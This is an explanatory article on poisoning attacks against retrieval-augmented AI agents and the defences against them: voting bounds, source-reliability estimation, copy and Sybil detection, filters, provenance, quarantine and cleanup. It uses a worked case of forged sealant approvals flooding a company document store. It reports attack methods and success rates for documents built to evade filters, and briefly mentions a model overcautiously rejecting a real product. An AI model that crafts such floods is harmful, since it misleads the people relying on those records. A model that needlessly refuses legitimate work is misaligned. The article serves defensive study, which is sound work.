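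For multiple-choice questions the system takes a majority vote, and a short derivation shows when no attacker can overturn it. Suppose the system reads k passages, of which f are false. Let a be the number of genuine passages that vote for the leading answer and b the number that vote for the runner-up. At worst, all f false passages vote for the runner-up, which then has b + f votes. The leading answer is certain to win if

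a > b + f, which is the same as a − b > f.

This holds whatever the false passages contain. But only k − f genuine passages remain, so a − b can never be more than k − f. The condition therefore requires k − f > f, or

f < k / 2.

If one of ten passages is false, a 5 to 3 vote among the genuine passages is safe. If four are false, the result among the six genuine passages must be 6 to 0, or 5 to 0 with one "I don't know". If five are false, no result among the genuine passages is safe.

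Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, counts how many replies contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. With ten replies and the default settings, a keyword has to appear in at least two replies, so it takes at least two false passages to add a keyword that no other passage supports.

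Xiang and colleagues tested two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with ten passages from Google Search per question. They proved that if one passage was false, the system would still correctly answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever that passage contained. For questions needing a short written answer, they could prove this for only 26% to 38%. When they attacked the system with one PoisonedRAG passage, the false answer appeared for 3% to 15% of questions, down from 37% to 80% without the defence. The guarantee weakened as the researchers allowed for more false passages, and disappeared at five out of ten.

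*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens beyond that limit. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Share of passages that are false | False answers, no defence | False answers, RobustRAG | Correct answers, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 51% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 37% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 23% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 15% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 11% |

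The condition a − b > f also depends on how many genuine passages answer the question, which can be far fewer than the search returns. The two refusals of the sealant give a = 2 and b = 0, so they outvote one false file but only tie with two, even if the system reads fifty passages. Results in *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fit this. CorruptRAG, which adds a single false document per question, succeeded against RobustRAG on 51% to 74% of questions from HotpotQA, compared with 20% to 39% from MS MARCO. HotpotQA questions were written to need facts from more than one passage, so a genuine passage read alone may produce only "I don't know", leaving few answers to outvote the false one.

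Ten sealant passages contain, on average, nine approvals and one refusal, so the vote goes 9 to 1 for the false claim. Voting also removes a possible advantage of the refusal, because the model never reads the laboratory's account of its test alongside the certificates, which describe no test. In the MILLSTONE experiments, one persuasive argument sometimes outweighed several opposing ones.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

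A vote can give more weight to sources that are usually right. But nobody may know which answers are right, and checking them by hand is slow. Truth discovery methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the correctness of the answers together. They assume that a reliable source tends to give correct answers, and that an answer is more likely to be correct if reliable sources give it.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied this idea to document stores in a system called RA-RAG. It uses an algorithm that Hongwei Li and Bin Yu proposed in 2014 for combining the answers of crowd workers:

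1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and provisionally accept the answer with the highest total.
3. Rescore each source by its agreement with the accepted answers: w = (answers that match) / (questions the source answered).
4. Set the source's new weight to v = Nw − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

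N is the number of different answers that sources could give, and RA-RAG sets it equal to the number of sources. A source that guessed at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time and get a weight of zero.

RA-RAG searches each source's documents separately, and the model writes one answer per source, so one source can't fill the whole context, however many files it adds. A second model replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing. To save computing time, the system consults only the four most reliable sources that have something relevant. If the system treated each account as a source, and a contributor uploaded all eighteen sealant files through one account, the files would get one vote, but spreading them across six accounts would make them count as six sources.

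Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, each with a 60% chance of having documents on any given question. When they had documents, reliable sources were correct 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10% of the time. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B answered correctly on Natural Questions. Without documents, it answered correctly 25.3% of the time.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | RA-RAG | Equal votes | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG |
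|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 61.2% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 63.4% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| 7 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 29.4% | 20.1% |

With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version that used the true reliability of every source. This looks like a way for two honest sources to defeat seven dishonest ones, but it depends on how the researchers generated the lies. Each unreliable source picked its false answer at random from nine possibilities, independently of the others. On an average question the true answer gets

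7 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.5 votes,

while the false answers get 3.9 votes between them, or about 0.43 each. The truth therefore leads before any reweighting. If the seven sources had all told the same lie, it would have received about 3.8 votes and led instead. The experiment didn't include coordinated lies, which are what flooding produces.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checkers and manual checks. Public claims like these get a lot of independent coverage, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with. They also warn that a reliable source can suddenly spread false information, for instance after someone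 hacks its account.

RA-RAG dates from 2024 and was tested on models that are now old. Two defences from 2026, ReliableRAG and the MIRAGE defence, score individual claims in the passages retrieved for a question. A firm can use them when no source has a long record, but they don't establish whether sources are independent either.

### Six accounts against two honest sources

This example shows how reliability scores can reward coordinated lying. The laboratory, the safety office and the six accounts behind the false files each answer ten questions about building products. The six accounts answer nine truthfully and lie about the sealant. In the table's second column, the system treats the accounts as six sources. In the third, it treats them as one because an administrator has found out that one person controls them.

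| | Six sources | One source |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each of the other nine questions | 8 to 0 for the truth | 3 to 0 for the truth |
| Vote on the sealant | 6 to 2 for the lie | 2 to 1 for the truth |
| Reliability score of the accounts | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reliability score of the honest sources | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sealant vote with the new weights | 42 to 12.4 for the lie | 4 to 1.7 for the truth |

The last row applies v = Nw − 1. With eight sources, each account gets a weight of 7 and each honest source gets 6.2. Further rounds change nothing, because the same answers win every time. The algorithm settles on a wrong conclusion and rates the only two sources that were correct about the sealant as the least reliable.

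Checking the answers by hand would correct the scores, but the lie would still win. If the firm knew the true answers to all ten questions when it set the weights, the accounts would score 0.9 and the honest sources 1.0, and the weighted vote on the sealant would go 37.2 to 14 for the lie. The accounts would lose only if they were right less than 42% of the time. A record of nine true answers is weak evidence about the tenth when the contributor chose in advance which question to lie about.

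The third column gives the right answer because it counts reports copied from one source as a single account, as the earlier odds calculation did. The same rule applies to the honest side, so if the safety office only repeated the laboratory's result, their two refusals also count as one and the vote is 1 to 1. Comparing documents then can't settle the question, and the firm has to find out whether the laboratory really issued the certificates.

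### Signs that sources copied one another

Nearly identical wording is the easiest sign of copying to measure. A common method lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document and calculates

similarity = (runs that appear in both) / (different runs that appear in either).

A 400-word file has 396 such runs. If somebody copies it and changes one word in the middle, five runs change, and the similarity is 391 / 401, or 97.5%. A paraphrase may share hardly any runs with the original, so this method detects lightly edited copies but misses rewritten text.

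A program can catch some paraphrases by comparing embeddings and looking for clusters of passages that lie unusually close together. But passages about the same subject lie close together anyway. An approval and a refusal of the same sealant may have similar embeddings, and so may two honest reports of the same test.

Upload records give evidence that doesn't depend on the documents' text. If six accounts were created in the same week and their files arrived minutes apart from one network address, the files look like one person's work, however varied they are. Similar patterns can have honest explanations, since suppliers may all upload on the afternoon before a tender closes, and an automated feed can put many people's files under one service account. Someone planting false files could also avoid this clustering by spreading the uploads over several months.

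Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava developed this idea in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), a paper on combining database records from many sources. Independent sources will often agree on a correct value because there is only one, but they will seldom make the same mistake by chance if many mistakes are possible.

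In a simplified version of their model, each source is wrong with probability e, and the n possible wrong values are equally likely. A copier takes each value from the other source with probability c. Each comparison multiplies the odds of copying, against independence, by one of these factors:

- same correct value: c / (1 − e) + (1 − c)
- same wrong value: cn / e + (1 − c)
- different values: 1 − c

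With e = 0.2 and c = 0.8, a shared correct value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, and a difference multiplies them by 0.2. A shared error multiplies them by about 40 if there are ten equally likely wrong values. If two certificates give the same wrong standard number, out of a thousand equally likely wrong numbers, the factor is about 4,000.

The lie about the sealant is weaker evidence than such a misprint, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. With n = 1 the factor is 4.2. Two of the six accounts share nine correct answers and one wrong one, which gives

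1.2⁹ × 4.2 ≈ 22.

For the two honest sources, which share ten correct answers, the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. The comparison therefore identifies the right pair, provided the system has established which answer about the sealant is wrong. If the system starts from the result of the 6 to 2 vote instead, the figures swap. The accounts then seem to share ten correct answers, while the laboratory and the safety office seem to share a mistake, so the firm would suspect its two honest sources of copying.

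Small details are safer to compare than the disputed claim. An agent can confirm that a street name is misspelt or that a standard number doesn't exist without first deciding whether the sealant is approved. But honest copies share errors too. If forty project folders hold the same outdated data sheet, they all contain the same misprint, even though nobody who saved it was lying.

The system should therefore count suspected copies as one source and keep at least one of them, since deleting the whole group could remove a true document. But if the system mistakes five separate laboratory tests for copies, counting them as one discards most of their evidence.

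### Why separate accounts don't prove separate people

A system that gives each account one vote has to ensure that each account belongs to a different person. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard this is without a trusted authority. He considered a network whose members know each other only through messages. One member can invent many identities, and the others have to work out which ones belong to separate members.

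Without an authority, they can test whether the identities have separate resources. They might send every identity a difficult calculation and require the answers within a minute, assuming one computer can solve only one in that time. But if the test has to be easy enough for the honest member with the least computing power, someone with ten times that power can pass it under ten names.

The network would also have to test all identities at the same moment. If it tests them on different days, a single computer can pass as one identity on Monday, another on Tuesday, and so on without limit. Simultaneous testing is impractical in a large network that people join at different times.

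Members could instead accept any newcomer whom several existing members vouch for. This fails once one person controls enough accepted identities, because those identities can vouch for any number of new ones. If the firm required three existing contributors to approve a new supplier account, the six accounts could approve a seventh by themselves.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about members' resources and how closely they coordinate. His argument covers identity checks that members carry out among themselves, so it doesn't rule out a firm preventing these attacks by verifying its own contributors. A firm already knows who its employees are and can set identity rules for other uploaders.

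Even perfect identity checks would not establish that documents are independent, because different people can get them from the same source. If one manufacturer sent certificates to six real subcontractors and each of them uploaded one, all six accounts would be genuine, but the approval would still come from a single source.

### Testing filters against varied floods

Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG to detect false passages that resemble each other too closely. For each question, it sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters using k-means. This method starts with two centres among the passages' embeddings, assigns each passage to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats the last two steps. TrustRAG then removes any cluster whose passages are suspiciously alike. A check for overlapping wording is meant to spare genuine passages grouped with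 a single false one.

In a second stage, the model writes what it can about the question from its training alone and compares this with the remaining passages. It groups passages that agree, discards those that seem false or irrelevant, and answers from either the passages or its training, whichever it rates as more reliable.

With TrustRAG, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers to between 1% and 18% of questions across three collections, with anywhere from a fifth to all of the passages false. The rate in every collection was highest when only a fifth were false. A single false passage has no near-copy to cluster with, so the first stage alone let through false answers to 47% to 50% of those questions. TrustRAG therefore does better against a flood than against a single file, the opposite of RobustRAG.

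Zhou and colleagues also varied the meaning, logic and style of the false documents. On Natural Questions, a system using the model Mistral Nemo 12B gave false answers to only 1% to 9% of questions when flooded with these documents. But it answered just 64% to 68% correctly, slightly less than the 70% the same model got right without any documents. The model's prior knowledge seems to account for much of the protection, as it did in the MIRAGE defence.

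Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG with three open-weight models, adding ten false documents per question that they had adapted to avoid forming a tight cluster. On HotpotQA, the adapted documents had a success rate of 23% to 29% against TrustRAG, compared with about 8% for the PoisonedRAG attack. On Natural Questions, the rates were 9–11% and 6–7%. Varying the false documents therefore weakens the filter but doesn't defeat it, at least on general knowledge. The adapted documents' success rate on HotpotQA was 24% with GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, and 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

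FilterRAG looks for another trace that mass-produced documents often leave. As Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out, a document written to match a question tends to repeat the words of the question and of the intended answer. Their system has a small language model answer the question from each passage, and then calculates

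density = (occurrences of words that match the question or answer) / (different words in the passage).

It discards passages whose density reaches a threshold, normally 0.2. The researchers tested it with equal numbers of genuine and false passages. The table shows results for GPT-4 on MS MARCO. With no false documents in the store, the model answered 85.1% of questions correctly.

| Threshold | False share of the passages kept | False answers | Correct answers |
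|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

At the default threshold, the filter worked almost as well as having a clean store. But it depends on recognising words with similar meanings. When Edemacu and colleagues counted only exact matches, the share of false passages among those kept rose from 6.5% to 41.5%, so simple synonyms would get many false documents past an exact-match filter. They also tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, whose documents contain many of the words the filter counts.

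Jung and colleagues didn't test FilterRAG, but they did test a simpler filter that removes any passage that closely repeats the question. It cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG to below 12%, while documents that didn't repeat the question succeeded 26% to 78% of the time. This suggests that such filters depend heavily on how the attacker writes. The eighteen sealant files might or might not repeat the question, depending on who wrote them.

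### True documents that resemble each other

A filter that removes similar documents also has to keep genuine ones. Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG with no attack on NeoQA, a collection of questions about invented news events. Because the events are fictional, a model can answer only from the documents, much like an agent that answers from a firm's private files. The table compares the results with those on HotpotQA, which covers general knowledge. Both tests use Llama 3.1 8B.

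| Collection | Correct with no documents | Correct with ordinary RAG | Correct with TrustRAG | Documents TrustRAG removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 13% |

On NeoQA, the filter removed almost all the documents, although every one was genuine, and the model did little better than with no documents. Genuine reports of one event resemble each other because they describe the same people, places and dates, which probably explains part of the loss. The threshold for suspicious similarity can't explain all of it, because accuracy stayed below 13% when the researchers varied the threshold from 0.10 to 0.99. The second stage may have contributed by rejecting documents that the model's own knowledge couldn't confirm.

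The second stage could also lead to the wrong answer in the sealant case. Even if the first stage correctly removes the eighteen approvals, a model whose own guess is that the sealant is approved may then reject the two remaining refusals because they conflict with that guess.

FilterRAG can make a similar mistake with short, clear documents. Suppose the safety office writes a memo that directly answers the site manager's question. If the memo has 25 different words, and words matching the question or answer occur eight times, its density is 8 / 25 = 0.32 and the filter discards it. A false certificate with 200 different words and 16 matches has a density of 16 / 200 = 0.08, so the filter keeps it.

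This conflicts with the earlier advice that a firm should write plain documents on dangerous questions in the words its staff use, because such documents deliberately have the feature that FilterRAG flags as suspicious. To follow that advice and also use FilterRAG, a firm would have to exempt documents whose origin it had verified itself.

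## Limiting who can add documents, and cleaning up afterwards

A firm can exempt a document from a similarity filter only if it knows who supplied the document. Knowing the supplier also lets the firm use several controls that don't require anyone to judge whether the document is true.

The best-known advice on such controls comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry on the databases that hold embeddings, names insiders as one source of false data. It recommends that firms accept data only from trusted and verified sources, separate the data of different user groups, and regularly audit stored data. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security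 vendor Invicti, the entry on these databases kept its scope and moved from eighth place to ninth, while the entry on data poisoning moved from fourth to fifth.

These rankings don't show how often flooding happens. They are based three quarters on practitioners' votes and one quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, which would rarely include a false certificate in one firm's store. OWASP also recommends controls without showing how much each one reduces false answers.

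### Verified contributors and signed files

A verified contributor is someone whose identity the firm has confirmed, for instance by checking payroll records or calling a supplier's office. If the firm also links all of a person's accounts, its log will show that one person, not six, uploaded the eighteen sealant files. The firm then acts as the central authority that Douceur's argument requires, but it still can't tell whether files from different people share an origin.

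A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The laboratory computes a hash of its report, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The firm checks the result with the laboratory's public key:

verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = true or false.

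*Data Provenance*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, recommends hashes, digital signatures and comparison with several sources. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a defence based on verified provenance for federal agencies whose systems answer questions about taxes, benefits and the law.

Anyone can type a name on a file, so a signature that is hard to forge is better evidence of who the file came from. If the laboratory signs 90% of its genuine files and forgers can produce a valid signature for only 1% of false ones, a valid signature multiplies the odds that a file is genuine by 90. The contents of a signed file may still be false, since a supplier can sign its own false data sheet.

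The signature covers a whole file, but the agent reads passages. So the upload service has to check the signature and label every passage with the result, the contributor, the upload time and the name of anyone who approved the file. The developer then has to filter passages by those labels or pass the labels to the model.

### Separate stores and contributor limits

OWASP recommends partitions mainly to stop one group of users from reading another group's data, but a firm can also use them to separate documents by level of trust. Suppose only the laboratory and the safety office can write to a trusted store, and the agent searches that store before an open one. The eighteen approvals can no longer push the two refusals out of the results, because the agent searches the two stores separately. But if the trusted store has nothing on the sealant, the agent searches the open store and finds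 the approvals.

The closest measured benefit comes from *AuthorityBench*, where models were more accurate when they chose web pages by their addresses, but those addresses were genuine. A trusted store needs equally reliable labels, and the firm has to keep its permissions up to date. In *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, Eric (2026) writes that such a system can fail if outside collaborators have permission to edit an official policy, or if a website keeps its high trust score after the domain changes hands.

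A firm can also limit how many retrieved passages come from one contributor. The search works down its ranking and skips further passages from anyone who has reached the limit. The table applies this limit to the sealant. It assumes that each of the six accounts uploaded three one-passage files, that the two refusals came from different contributors, and that all twenty passages match the question equally well.

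| Limit | Chance of no refusal among five passages | Chance of no refusal among ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 24% |
| Two passages per account | 55% | 19% |
| One passage per account | 42% | 0% |
| One passage per person, with the six accounts linked | 0% | 0% |

A limit of one passage per account does little when the model reads five passages, because each account has three chances to rank highly and five accounts are enough to fill all five places. If it reads ten, the model always receives both refusals, but also six approvals. Once the firm links the accounts, the model receives two refusals and one approval.

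These figures are calculations, not test results. Tests of RA-RAG, the closest tested method, didn't include coordinated lies. A limit also depends on accurate contributor records. If an automated feed uploads everybody's files under one service account, a limit of one passage could remove a genuine refusal.

### Quarantine and human approval

A quarantine keeps new files out of the search until somebody has reviewed them. Suppose the firm lets in four files about any one product each week and quarantines the rest, whichever accounts they come from. If all eighteen certificates arrive in one afternoon, four enter the store and fourteen wait. The store then holds four approvals and two refusals, so a search that returns five passages must include at least one refusal. A weekly limit of four files per account would hold back none of the certificates, because each account uploaded only three.

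A patient contributor could avoid the quarantine by uploading one certificate a week for eighteen weeks. Genuine files also arrive in bursts, for instance after a manufacturer recalls a product. Holding a recall notice for two days could do more harm than the false certificates the rule is meant to catch, so someone has to review quarantined files quickly.

Human approval comes later, when the agent is about to act on a claim. *OWASP ASI06 Explained*, a summary by the security company Zealynx of separate OWASP guidance on agents, recommends human review before an agent saves memories that affect high-stakes decisions. The firm could let the agent answer questions about the sealant freely but require the safety officer's approval before it orders any for a drinking-water system.

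In the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list, misinformation ranked near the top, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. Invicti quotes the explanation that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when a model's output drives a decision. The same guidance advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage instead. The incident figures are evidence of the problem, but they don't show how well human approval works.

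The safety officer's approval helps only if she checks something outside the store, such as the laboratory's register. If she only reads the agent's summary and opens the certificates it cites, she sees the same false evidence as the agent. Asking her to approve every answer would probably also make her less careful, so the firm should require her approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

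The flood through six accounts is the easiest case for most of these controls. The table shows how they apply to other variants of the sealant attack.

| Control | Trusted insider | Stolen account | One well-placed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Only record who uploaded the file | Record the wrong person | Stop it only if the contributor is unverified |
| Signatures | Expose a file falsely attributed to the laboratory | Fail if the thief can also use the laboratory's key | Expose a forged laboratory report, but not a false report signed by its real author |
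| Separate stores | Fail if the insider can write to the trusted store | Fail if the account can write to the trusted store | Help if the file is in the open store and the trusted store covers the subject |
| Contributor limit | Cuts a flood to the permitted number of passages | Cuts a flood, but each further stolen account adds to the allowance | No effect |
| Quarantine | Delays a sudden flood | Delays a sudden flood | No effect |
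| Human approval | Fails if the insider is the approver | Works if the approver checks with the laboratory | Works if the approver checks with the laboratory |

Some systems lower a contributor's trust score when their behaviour changes. In a test of *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for groups of agents, one agent wrote normally for a while and then started adding contradictory content, and its trust score fell by 72%. This resembles an attack by an insider or through a stolen account, but the test used software agents, and a lower score doesn't show that fewer false claims reached an answer. If the false files agree with each other, such a system could also wrongly treat the laboratory's refusal as the contradictory content.

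### Why deleting the file is not enough

If an administrator deletes the eighteen certificates, the search index may still hold their passages and embeddings. Google's File Search, for example, keeps this data after the raw file is deleted. A cache (a temporary copy that speeds up repeated requests) may also still hold old results.

Eric demonstrated the problem with an invented refund policy. The approved version gave customers 30 days to claim a refund, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. The experiment used a small search system and Google's Gemma 4 model, with five runs at each of four stages: before the edit, after the edit entered the search collection, after it was withdrawn, and after the collection was rebuilt.

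After the withdrawal, the source record correctly showed the 30-day policy as current, but all five searches still returned the 180-day version. After the system rebuilt its collection, none did. An administrator can therefore see a correct source record while the model reads the withdrawn text. A failed rebuild or a stalled queue would have the same effect as an attack. The design guaranteed this result because only a rebuild could update the collection, so it doesn't measure how often real products fail this way.

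A better test of the cleanup is to repeat the questions that first returned the false files and inspect the passages that reach the model. The firm should repeat the test after clearing caches and after restoring any backup, because an old backup can bring the false files back.

Cleanup also needs to cover the agent's own output. The agent may have told twelve site managers that the sealant was approved, saved a note, included the note in a weekly summary and ordered 400 cartridges. Removing the certificates undoes none of this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that recovery should cover memories, summaries and anything else the system produced from a false source. According to the survey, earlier attack studies give reasons for this requirement but don't prove it.

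### Tracing and rollback

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system in which users press a button to report a wrong answer, and a program then searches the store for the texts that caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a later system for the same purpose. Its developers tested it against 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest with 16.7 million texts. They report high accuracy in every setting, including those with unreliable user reports, several attackers at once, and three attacks designed to evade the system.

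These results are evidence that a firm can find the false texts behind a known error, but somebody has to notice the error first, and the site managers are unlikely to. Once someone reports it, the firm can use its upload log to find other files from the person who uploaded the false texts, including any about products nobody has asked about yet.

The firm then has to trace forwards, from the files to everything derived from them. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, this requires links between evidence, memory, state changes and actions, and those links must survive summarising and paraphrasing. When the system deletes a memory, it should record the reason, the evidence against the memory, and the later claims and actions that the memory affected.

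A trace can fail even when the system records most links. In the sealant case, a chain might run from the file to a passage, an answer, a note, a weekly summary and an order, which makes five links. If the system records each link with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of tracing the order back to the file is r⁵, or about 59% when r is 90%. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* acknowledges that recovery can be complete only for the descendants that the investigation has found.

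*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, includes a direct test of recovery. Its designers put 30 false or malicious entries into a memory and compared seven cleanup procedures using the score

recovery = [2ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR.

ER measures how well the procedure removed the bad entries, UR how much useful memory it kept, and RR how well it prevented the bad entries from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. A procedure that reached 80% on all three measures would score 0.64. The best result in the test was also 0.64, achieved by deleting every entry with an untrusted source.

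Scanning the entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. The scanners came from OWASP Agent Memory Guard, a free tool that looks for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, so plausible false facts passed through. The result doesn't cover the tool's other features, which include saving and restoring snapshots of a memory, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. The tool's developer had tested it on 40 hand-picked attacks.

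Deleting entries by source eliminated every class of bad entry except one of the five, called "entangled". These are presumably entries that mix false content with useful content, such as a note that merges the sealant approvals with correct details about drying time. *MemSecBench* (2026), another test of memory attacks, counts a repair as a failure if the false meaning survives or if good information is removed along with it. It is safer to rebuild a merged note from the sources that remain. If the agent made the note from nine approvals and one refusal, the rebuilt note would record the refusal.

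Deleting by source also requires records that trace each memory to its original source. *SuperLocalMemory* stores which agent created each memory, how the memory arrived, the creator's trust score at the time and every later change, so an administrator can isolate everything one agent wrote. But in the sealant case the firm's own agent wrote the false note, so the creator field would list that agent and not the six accounts. The note also needs links to the files it was based on.

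Restoring an earlier snapshot avoids the need to find each false entry, but it discards every good entry added since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a restored agent may also send a payment again or restore a permission that somebody had revoked. The firm's agent, for example, might order another 400 cartridges. To prevent this, the system has to record irreversible actions outside the snapshot and check that record before acting. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey, about 6%, offered any way to roll back a memory.

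*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of how memory systems handle withdrawn information, cites earlier work that calls verified forgetting an open problem. Verified forgetting is even harder when the firm has trained a model on the agent's answers. Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on the truth may not correct such a model's decisions. Restoring a copy saved before the model was trained on those answers is more reliable, if the firm kept one.

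The firm should keep the false files, because investigators may need them, but it can move them to an archive that no agent searches. It also has to tell the twelve site managers that the pipes they have already sealed need checking, since they won't learn this from any change to the software.

### What these rules cost

Rules that favour established sources can hide an accurate report from somebody with less standing. Suppose the trusted store lists a sealant as approved, and a site inspector uploads a report of it breaking down in a water tank, which goes into the open store. If the agent stops searching once it finds an answer in the trusted store, nobody who asks about the sealant will see the inspector's report.

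Corrections can run into the same problem. The manufacturer might change the formula and obtain a genuine approval, and a subcontractor might upload it a month before the safety office replaces its old refusal. An agent that always prefers the trusted store would give an outdated answer for that month. Preferring the newest file wouldn't help, because the eighteen false certificates could also have later dates.

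A reasonable compromise is to have the agent also search the open store for newer documents that contradict the trusted answer, and send any it finds to a person for review. Counting all of one person's files as a single objection would keep a flood from filling the review queue. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends giving users, operators and auditors a way to challenge the system's stored information and reopen a recovery. Here, that would let the inspector appeal if a filter or cleanup hid her report.

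### When an agent should challenge its user's files

The strongest reason to follow the user's documents is that they often contain facts the model can't have learned anywhere else. If a file gives €9 a cartridge as the firm's negotiated price, a typical price from the model's training is poor evidence against it. The firm also decides some facts itself, such as its refund period, so a model that finds 180 days implausible has no grounds to substitute 30. Too much suspicion can also make an agent useless, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real product it was supposed to help with.

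This argument is weaker for claims that the firm can't make true by its own decision, such as the claim that a sealant is safe for drinking water. The people who drink the water also bear the risk, and they never chose to trust the files. Calling these "the user's files" can also be misleading, because in a shared store the site manager may not have written, uploaded or even opened the certificates. By questioning the certificates, the agent may be protecting her from another contributor.

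How confident the agent should be before following a file depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the file is right, F the cost of following it when it is wrong, and O the cost of overruling it when it is right. Following the file has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and overruling it has an expected cost of pO. Following is cheaper when

p > F / (F + O).

Suppose replacing contaminated pipework would cost €50,000, while needlessly choosing another sealant would cost €200. The agent should then follow the approval only if it is more than 99.6% likely to be right. If a file gives a price, and wrongly trusting or wrongly rejecting it would cost €50 either way, the threshold is 50%. So the agent can reasonably follow one file and challenge another from the same contributor. Real costs are harder to estimate, and harm to people's health is hard to express in euros.

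The middle course is to show the user the conflict and where each claim came from. The agent could tell the site manager that the laboratory and the safety office list no approval, and that one person uploaded all eighteen files that list one. If reading this warning and asking the safety office costs €5 of her time and leads to the right decision, warning her is the cheapest choice for the sealant over a wide range of probabilities. At p = 0.9, following the file has an expected cost of €5,000 and overruling it €180. When the claim is a price that is 95% likely to be right, following the file has an expected cost of only €2.50, so a warning would cost more than it saves.

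The agent could also mislead site managers by how it describes a conflict. "Eighteen documents support this and two contradict it" would repeat the false impression of broad agreement that the contributor created, and "sources disagree" would make a forged certificate look as credible as a laboratory test. The agent therefore needs the contributor and signature records described above. Site managers would also learn to ignore frequent warnings, so the agent should save them for conflicts that could change a decision.

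The agent also can't show a conflict if the flood of false files has kept both refusals out of its context. Even a single false file produces no conflict if nobody else has written about its subject. If the use is dangerous, the agent should then tell the site manager that the approval is based on one unconfirmed file, and ask the safety officer to check with the laboratory before anyone orders the sealant.
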